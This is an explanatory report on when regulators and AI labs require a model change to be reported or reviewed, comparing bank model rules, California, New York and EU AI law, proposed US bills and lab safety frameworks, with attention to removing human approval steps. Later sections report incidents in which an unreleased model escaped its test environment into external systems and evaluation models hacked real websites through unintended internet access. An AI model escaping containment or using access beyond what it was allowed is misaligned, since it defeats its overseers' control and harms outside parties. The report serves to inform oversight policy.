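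Some respondents also wanted lighter treatment for models that a bank recalibrates with new data, warning that the rules might discourage machine learning, which can involve frequent updates. The EBA replied that credit risk isn't supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. A bank must assess every update to a rating system used to calculate capital requirements. Adding the latest year of data normally requires notice after the change, while a broader recalibration requires notice beforehand.

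### The ECB lets banks start sooner

The ECB has also announced a faster approval process for material changes to credit-risk models, starting on 1 October 2026. A bank will be able to put a change into use shortly after submitting a complete application, provided its internal control function has first credibly confirmed that the model meets the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. The ECB will still grant permission, but in most cases it will no longer inspect the model on site beforehand. It can require the older, slower process in sensitive cases.

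To reduce the risk of acting before it has investigated a model on site, the ECB limits how far the bank's risk weights can fall until then. After a material change, they may not fall below 98 per cent of their current level, so if a new model would lower them by 10 per cent, the bank gets only a 2 per cent reduction at first. After a material extension, they may not fall at all before the investigation.

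The arrangement lets a bank correct a faulty model quickly without rewarding it for an overly optimistic one. It relies more on the bank's own staff, as the FAA's delegation of certification work relied on Boeing's, but the bank has to wait for most of the financial benefit. The limit applies only to risk weights, so it wouldn't restrain a bank whose main gain came from replacing staff with an automated process.

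### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2 in the United States

The main US guidance on bank models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. In April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as more closely tailored to each bank's risks. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

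The US guidance covers models throughout a bank, while the EU tiers apply only to capital models. Both US documents are mainly about how a bank should control its own models, and neither sorts changes into approval and notification tiers.

| Matter | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Banks should validate material changes | The timing and extent of validation depend partly on how often and how much the model changes |
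| New use | Monitoring should check that any extension beyond the original scope is valid | Sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing existing controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, its importance and the available data |
| Human overrides | Frequent overrides may mean that the model needs revision | The sections on monitoring and outcomes don't discuss overrides |

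SR 11-7 was more specific about changes than SR 26-2, which leaves more to the bank's judgement. SR 11-7 expected banks to control changes to a model's code so that only approved people could alter it and an auditor could trace what they had done. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk function, whereas the EU draft requires prior notice when a bank moves its validation team.

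SR 26-2 recognises that a model can become riskier without changing. The Federal Reserve says that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. Risk also depends on what the bank uses the output for and how much it matters to business decisions. If a bank starts out using a score as advice and later uses it to decide loan applications automatically, the score arguably has more influence and deserves closer oversight. The guidance doesn't mention removing a human decision-maker, so this is an inference.

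A bank may also decide that a model is too unimportant for full oversight. It should then watch for conditions that could make the model important later. This could help catch a gradual expansion in use, provided that the bank monitors how people use the output as well as how accurate it is.

The agencies say that the guidance doesn't set enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so poorly that unsafe or unsound practices result. An examiner therefore couldn't criticise a bank merely for skipping a recommended review of a new use, but could object if the bank handled the model unsafely.

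### What applies to a bank's AI agents?

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because, the Federal Reserve says, both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other AI models and traditional statistical models. It says that a bank's ordinary risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool it doesn't cover.

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications, and a loan officer makes each decision. The bank then adds an AI agent that reads the score, asks the applicant for missing documents and grants the loan. SR 26-2 would still cover the scoring model but not the agent. The bank might validate the score carefully but have no model guidance on when the agent should be allowed to act alone.

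The bank could also automate the decision with a fixed rule, such as approving every applicant above a certain score. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it might not cover the approval rule, even though it would cover the score. In both cases, most of the added autonomy lies outside what the guidance treats as a model.

Other duties still apply. The agencies can act if a bank's use of an agent is unsafe or unsound, and consumer protection law also covers decisions made by software. For example, a lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant the reasons or explain how to obtain them. These duties concern the bank's conduct and what happens to customers, but they don't create a general requirement to tell a supervisor each time an agent gains another permission.

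The agencies have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request asks the public for evidence and opinions, so it wouldn't create a reporting duty. It could lead to one only if the agencies followed it with a rule.

### Britain and Canada define models more broadly

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. It covers models used across the bank and, unlike SR 26-2, does not exclude generative and agentic AI. Its definition of a model includes systems that produce qualitative results as well as numbers, so it is easier to apply to an AI system that produces written recommendations. A bank would still have to decide whether a particular agent met the definition.

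Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying its controls to important rule-based decision systems that aren't models. A rule that automatically approves loan applications scoring above a threshold could therefore be subject to those controls in Britain, even though SR 26-2 would exclude it. The bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework, which gives that person a reason to ask how the bank classifies changes. These are supervisory expectations about internal control, and they don't require the bank to report every change to a model.

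When Britain left the EU, it kept its own version of Regulation 529/2014 on changes to capital models, so the EBA's revision won't automatically apply there.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its revised guideline E-23 in 2025. The guideline will apply from May 2027 to federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, and it gives a model's level of autonomy as an example of what an institution can consider when rating the model's risk.

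Under E-23, a bank could give a model a higher risk rating because the model acted with less human involvement, even if its predictions hadn't changed. The higher rating should lead to closer oversight inside the bank. But the bank assigns the rating itself, and E-23 sets no point at which the bank must report an increase in autonomy to the regulator.

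## Which changes to an AI model or its use must developers report by law?

No US law in force specifically requires an AI developer to report that a model now acts without a person's approval. California requires a public report on each new or "substantially modified" version of the most powerful models, but large developers decide what counts as substantially modified. The EU comes closer to requiring such a report, because its tests for significant changes include changes in human oversight.

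A reporting duty can depend on a change to the model, a change in how people use it, or the date. If a developer removes the step at which a person approves a model's actions but leaves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, a rule that counts only retraining would not require the developer to report this change.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 was the first US state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and places extra duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

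The main duties are in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Among other things, the report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

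The section doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. One lab could count any change that lets a model act with less supervision, while another could count only retraining. This gives developers more discretion than most self-classification in medicine and banking, where the regulator writes the test and the company applies it. The closest parallel is the EU banking draft, which lets banks set some of their own limits.

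The law requires a large developer to comply with the definition it has published and to publish any material change to its framework. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the section doesn't require a lab to choose a broad definition. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they can apply the phrase without disclosing how they interpret it.

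California's lawmakers were mainly concerned with what models can do. In its findings, the legislature describes reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The thresholds developers must set in their frameworks also concern capabilities.

Autonomy does appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful human oversight". The potential harm must be very large, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A lab whose agent can run code on other people's networks would have good reason to treat removing human approval as a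 substantial modification. The risk from the retailer's refund agent is far below that level.

### California's three-monthly summaries

A developer must publish the transparency report when it makes a model available to others. A lab can give its own research agents more freedom without publishing one, which is why the law has a separate duty for internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing.

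With a calendar duty like this, nobody has to decide whether a change was large enough to report. Suppose the retailer had to tell a regulator every three months what its refund agent was allowed to do. The first report would show the agent deciding 60 per cent of refunds on its own, up from none, and the second would show 95 per cent. The regulator would see the total increase even though each monthly change had looked minor. Splitting a large change into five smaller ones would gain the retailer little, since the agent would have the same authority on the reporting date.

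California's version is weaker than this example because a lab has to summarise its risk assessments, not list what its agents may do. If staff removed an approval step and saw no reason to reassess the risk, the next summary might not mention the change. Someone at the lab would still be choosing which changes deserve attention, but earlier, when deciding what to reassess. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight, so a lab would struggle to justify never assessing them, though it would still have a lot of freedom over what to examine.

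Allowing another schedule could also weaken the duty. If a lab tied its summaries to major model releases, and the state accepted that as reasonable, reporting would again depend on changes to the model. Even the default schedule allows a delay of up to three months, and in that time the refund agent went from deciding no cases alone to deciding most of them. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't compare one with the next.

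### New York's law starts in January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as close to California's law in many respects.

The trigger is almost the same. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers' frameworks must also cover risks from internal use, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

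New York may end up with a more consistent test, though. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that power extends to the meaning of "substantially modified", the office could name removing human approval as an example. Otherwise, New York will probably rely on developers' own definitions, as California does.

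### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to screen job applicants or a lender uses it to assess people's creditworthiness. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

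A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. One of those requirements is human oversight suited to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Removing an approval step can therefore be a substantial modification even if the model stays the same.

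Suppose a recruitment tool suggests which applicants to reject and a recruiter confirms each rejection. The provider then removes the confirmation step, so the tool rejects applicants itself. The provider might argue that oversight is still adequate because recruiters can read a log and reverse any decision. The Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't generally require them to approve every action. The provider's argument would be much weaker if the first assessment had relied on the recruiter's confirmation to catch errors.

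The exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. If a provider describes future changes in its technical documentation and assesses them at the start, they don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it, but for most uses on the EU's high-risk list, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. So a provider could plan from the start to remove the recruiter's confirmation later, without any outside body approving the plan. It would still have to show that the later version met the requirements.

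For the same reason, a regulator may not learn of the change even if there is a new assessment. The provider keeps the documentation for the authorities to inspect. It must also keep the system's entry in an EU database up to date, but that entry might not describe an individual approval step. In ICH's terms, this is closer to recording a change than to notifying anyone of it.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone these duties. They will apply from December 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

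### The EU's compute test

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the provider learns that it will.

Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider of such a model itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵.

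This spares companies that make small adjustments from duties meant for major developers, and it gives them a clear number to check. But it is no use for detecting added autonomy, because removing an approval step or giving an agent access to a payment system takes no training and would therefore measure zero.

The test applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. If the original provider trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue.

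### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers changes in autonomy more directly. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

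| Change | Does it count under the Code? |
|---|---|
| The model gets new tools | Yes, if material; the Code gives additional tools as an example |
| A company builds the model into a new kind of system | Yes, if the model's use or integration changes materially |
| The model gets wider permissions | Probably, if material, as a change in what its surroundings allow it to do |
| A person no longer approves its actions | Probably, if material; the Code lists the level of human oversight among its sources of risk |

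The last two answers are inferences from the Code's reference to changes in a model's "affordances", roughly what its tools and surroundings let it do. The Code's examples of when to update a report don't include permissions or approval steps, but both seem to fit that term.

The provider compares each change with the explanation in its last report, so small changes can add up. If the report relied on a person approving every payment, the provider should check whether that explanation still holds after five small reductions in approvals, taken together. But the provider makes this judgement itself, and people can disagree about what "materially" means. Once the provider updates the report, it compares later changes with the new version.

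When a provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It should then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days, but it does not need the Office's approval before the release.

The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. This brings back some of the classification that a fixed date is supposed to avoid, because the provider must judge whether these have changed. A provider that overlooked the removal of an approval step could wrongly rely on the exception.

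### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the commitments include internal controls, internal and external audits and oversight by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that there is no penalty for missing the date. The companies also face January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors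 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

All of these dates are for setting up oversight, and none depends on a change to a model. That could be an advantage, because an auditor with enough access might find changes that a lab had never classified as significant. But to notice that an approval step had been removed, the auditor would need a record of what the lab's agents had been allowed to do before. The control standards could require labs to keep that record.

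### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress put forward three major proposals on frontier AI in late 2026, and none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ in how they would treat a model whose developer gives it more autonomy after release.

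**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the first version of the bill, which the House referred to committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), used California's trigger, a "substantial modification," but defined it by deployment. The term meant a significant change in how developers deploy a model, "such as" adding a new feature or releasing the weights, that made an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

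That definition fits added autonomy much better than a test based on retraining. A new mode that let a lab's customers run an agent without approving its actions would arguably be a new feature. But the definition is partly circular, since a lab that saw no need for a risk assessment could conclude that the modification wasn't substantial. The July text dealt with this by requiring the regulator to set criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the regulator could use them to specify whether removing human approval counts as substantial.

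The bill would still apply only to models above a compute threshold. Compute used for later substantial modifications counts toward that threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but giving a model a new permission adds no compute. A smaller model would stay outside the bill no matter how much autonomy its developer gave it.

The July text also had stricter scheduled reporting duties than California's law. Large developers would have sent the regulator summaries of their internal-use risk assessments at least every three months, unless it agreed to a different schedule. The largest would also have hired a licensed outside organisation to assess how well they managed risk, including risk from internal use. That organisation would have reported to the regulator at least every six months, so developers would not have been the only ones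 deciding what to report.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its effect on autonomy would depend on what the approval covers. If it covered only the model, a developer could get approval for a version that asks permission before acting and later switch off the requests. If it also covered the conditions of use, the developer would have to go back to the regulator to make that change. The aviation committee's proposal on automatic landing raised a similar problem.

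**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It might not count running an existing model with fewer human approvals as a new deployment. But Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

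A required level of oversight, unlike a reporting category, would not depend on how a lab classified a change. If CAISI required a person to approve certain actions, a lab that removed the approval would be breaking the requirement. CAISI would first have to decide which actions need approval and what counts as meaningful approval. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

### Who removes the approval step?

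Whether each rule requires a report also depends on who makes the change and where. A lab might remove the approval step for agents that do its own research or in a product it sells, or a customer might switch it off. The results in this table are inferences because none of these rules discusses this exact change.

| Rule | Lab's own research agents | Product the lab sells | Customer's own setting |
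|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In the next summary, if a risk assessment covers it | Public report if the lab's definition covers it | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No transparency report | As in California, unless the state sets its own test | No report |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Probably outside the rules | New assessment if oversight or purpose is affected and the change was unplanned | The same, and the customer may take on the provider's duties |
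| EU Code of Practice | Probably no update if the version on sale is unchanged | Updated report before release, if material | Updated report if the lab learns of a material change in use |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In a regular summary or outside assessment, if either covers it | Public report if the change makes a risk assessment necessary | No report |

Regular reports matter most for agents a lab uses internally, because there may be no release to trigger other reporting requirements. An agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a lab usually isn't a high-risk system under EU law, since that category focuses on uses such as hiring and credit. The lab could therefore give the agent a great deal of autonomy without a new EU assessment.

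Settings that customers choose themselves are the hardest to cover. When the Claude Code users in Anthropic's study switched on full automatic approval, they were using an option the company had already released, so they changed neither the model nor the product. Under the US rules, a lab should examine such an option when it first offers it. The lab might assume then that few people will use it, and only the EU's Code clearly expects the lab to revisit its report if that assumption proves wrong.

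## How do AI labs decide that a change needs a new safety review?

AI labs mostly start a new safety review when they have a new or much more capable model, or on a set date. Giving an existing model more tools or removing a human check can also lead to a review, but usually only if the lab's own staff judge that the change matters.

Each lab writes its own safety framework, which sets the triggers for a new review. The framework names the dangers the lab tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards it plans to apply once a model can pose those dangers. Labs adopted these frameworks voluntarily, although California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of evaluations among the features the frameworks share.

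### Current triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The table compares it with the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Yes, if it is public and significantly more capable than those already analysed | Yes, for every frontier model released externally | Yes, at the first external release of a frontier model |
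| Updated model | Same test as for a new model | Yes, if capability rises unexpectedly far | Yes, if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| Compute or fine-tuning | No longer | No longer | No longer |
| Date | Every three to six months | None in this framework | No fixed interval |
| Access, tools or permissions | Reported later, if the change affects a safeguard and is noteworthy | Yes, if a significant change makes earlier reports inapplicable | No separate trigger |
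| Internal use | Yes, if the model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach its danger level for AI research |

Anthropic publishes scheduled Risk Reports covering all its released models, the dangers they pose and the safeguards in place. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when a new model meets one of the tests in the table. It did this for Mythos Preview, for example, and judged that model's overall risk to be very low but higher than that of earlier models.

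A Risk Report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic removed a human check the day after that date, the change might not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months. All five steps in the earlier refund example would fit within that time. The next report would then show the whole increase at once, if it described what the agent could do without approval.

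Anthropic's policy also requires that once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company either keep to the description or report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists reviews of proposed code changes among the controls on the company's internal agents. If Anthropic let agents skip those reviews, it would probably have to disclose the change, even if the model stayed the same. But the company decides what is noteworthy, and the rule doesn't cover safeguards that no report has described.

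OpenAI's framework sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The company doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and management can accept or reject the advice.

The OpenAI trigger that best fits a gain in autonomy is a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. A mode in which an agent no longer asks for approval could well count as one. The test, which OpenAI judges for itself, is whether its existing reports on the model still apply, so several small changes could add up, as they can under the EU's Code of Practice.

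OpenAI's separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, uses compute thresholds set by law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reassesses its reports on these models every six months and revises them if further training or new integrations raise the risk.

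Focusing on capability is reasonable if a lab tests a model with every tool it might ever have and no human checks, because the results show the worst the model could do, and a later change in permissions can't make that worse. The aviation committee's exception for automatic landing follows similar logic. Capability alone is not enough when the lab's case for safety also depends on restrictions or monitoring, because removing those can make the model more dangerous without making it more capable.

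### The older compute triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set numerical thresholds for a full assessment. The company carried one out when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model it had fully assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. For example, doubling both increases effective compute fourfold.

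Several small steps could together set off this trigger. Suppose each new version had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. The first three versions would have 1.6, about 2.6 and about 4.1 times the baseline. The third would need a full assessment, even though it was no bigger a step than the others.

In 2023, Anthropic originally set the interval for fine-tuning at three months. It missed that interval by three days in 2024 and then extended it to six months, saying the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

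OpenAI's 2023 draft framework used a twofold increase in effective compute as the trigger for a new evaluation. In the first edition of its framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all since dropped their numerical triggers. Anthropic replaced its own with the schedule of Risk Reports and the looser test of whether a model is "significantly more capable".

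Effective compute, like the EU's compute test, was never a good measure of autonomy, but Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get further testing, but not automatically stronger safeguards. The tests, which included software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, measured what a model could do alone rather than what it was allowed to do.

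The current policy has no such checkpoint, but one of its thresholds depends partly on use. That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals independently and deceptively. A company could push a model over it without any new training by giving the model more access. Anthropic plans to respond by describing the models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

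### The dispute over GPT-4.1

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report that labs usually publish with a new model. OpenAI had advertised it as a clear improvement on GPT-4o, particularly at coding. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a separate card.

Critics thought the improvements were a reason to publish a safety report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that such reports mattered more as models became more sophisticated.

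OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. The company also began publishing some of its safety test results, including results for GPT-4.1, on a new web page.

OpenAI's baseline for GPT-4.1 was its most capable model, while the critics' baseline was the model GPT-4.1 improved on. OpenAI's choice makes sense for dangers that depend on raw ability, since a weaker model is unlikely to give much more help to someone building a weapon. It works less well for dangers that depend on how a model behaves. The AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did after the same training.

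Comparing models' intelligence would also miss most gains in autonomy. Heidecke's point about new ways of interacting is more useful here. By that standard, a model newly able to act without asking might need a new report even if it were no more intelligent than before.

Autonomy was central to another dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without safeguards its framework required at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. A lab's judgement about autonomy can therefore determine which safeguards apply, as well as whether it publishes a report.

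### When the model stays the same

Users of coding agents can increase autonomy by changing a setting. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but it also has modes in which it edits files without asking or skips all permission checks. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto" mode, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether an action is safe enough to run. Anthropic explained that users had been approving 93 per cent of permission requests anyway. The retailer in the refund example gave much the same reason for its fourth step.

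Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom and that its longest uninterrupted runs were growing. The researchers used software that summarises conversations without showing them to staff. They also examined nearly a million tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email.

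The researchers estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of these tool calls and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and the researchers couldn't link separate requests into whole sessions, so the figures are rough. The study also found that between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

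Findings like these don't trigger a new assessment under Anthropic's current policy, and they didn't under the policy in force when the study came out. The earlier policy based that decision on compute and fine-tuning, while the current one bases it mainly on whether a model is significantly more capable or poses greater risks. The next scheduled Risk Report could cover the findings, but users' growing trust in an agent doesn't make that report due sooner.

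Anthropic used the study to argue for better monitoring of agents after release. It opposed rules that would require people to approve every action, because these would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports that view. But monitoring leads to a new review only if someone has decided in advance which findings should trigger one, and Anthropic didn't propose any in the study.

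Tools can change a model's risk too. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model the company's first Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, if it had suitable tools and access, the model could discover new security flaws by itself and use them to attack a wide range of well-defended targets, with no human directing it along the way. It is sensible to assume such tools and access when rating a model, because the rating then still holds if a customer connects more tools later.

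### Agents inside the lab

Labs use their most capable agents on their own research, sometimes long before release. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report must cover any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whether or not it plans to release the model. Separately from its scheduled reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly.

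Both rules leave a lot to interpretation. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when the model goes into use, and the policy doesn't define "fully autonomous". The refund agent in the earlier example ended up deciding 95 per cent of cases alone, which isn't fully autonomous in the ordinary sense. A research agent might not be either if a person still glanced at its plans once a week. The explicit trigger might not apply to such a model, though Anthropic can include it for other reasons.

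Still, reporting on internal models has revealed useful information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes two internal models that the August report disclosed. One, "Model 2", was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic intended to use it only internally. It scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A framework that covered only released models would not have required any public analysis of Model 2.

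The same report disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Thezvi mentions a separate incident in which models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past records. Nobody had decided to give the models this access, so there was no change to classify.

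### OpenAI's review at each stage

During an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI in July 2026, an unreleased model got out of its test environment and into external systems. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At about the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave these two developments as the reasons for tighter safeguards in August.

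OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. It also said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Then another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

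During this second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a new trigger. It argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

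OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out a system in which a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computing environments; no live internet access during frontier training |
| Use by staff | Alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended; close monitoring |
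| Release | Protection against misuse and against harmful behaviour by the model itself, at large scale |

OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These reviews depend on where a model will be used, so a model can need a new one even if its capabilities haven't changed since the last. This helps catch increases in autonomy, because a model that staff use for their work can usually reach more real systems than one in an isolated test. The review also happens before the model gets the extra access, whereas Anthropic's scheduled reports may come months later.

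But the stages are broad. Once staff are using an agent, a team could give it another tool or stop requiring approval for its code without moving it to a new stage. OpenAI's monitoring might catch bad behaviour, but only after the agent had the new freedom. The stage reviews alone wouldn't have prevented the July incident either, since the model was still in testing when it reached outside systems, so better containment was the more direct remedy.

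### When is AI research twice as fast?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company has crossed it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons probably related to automation. For the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

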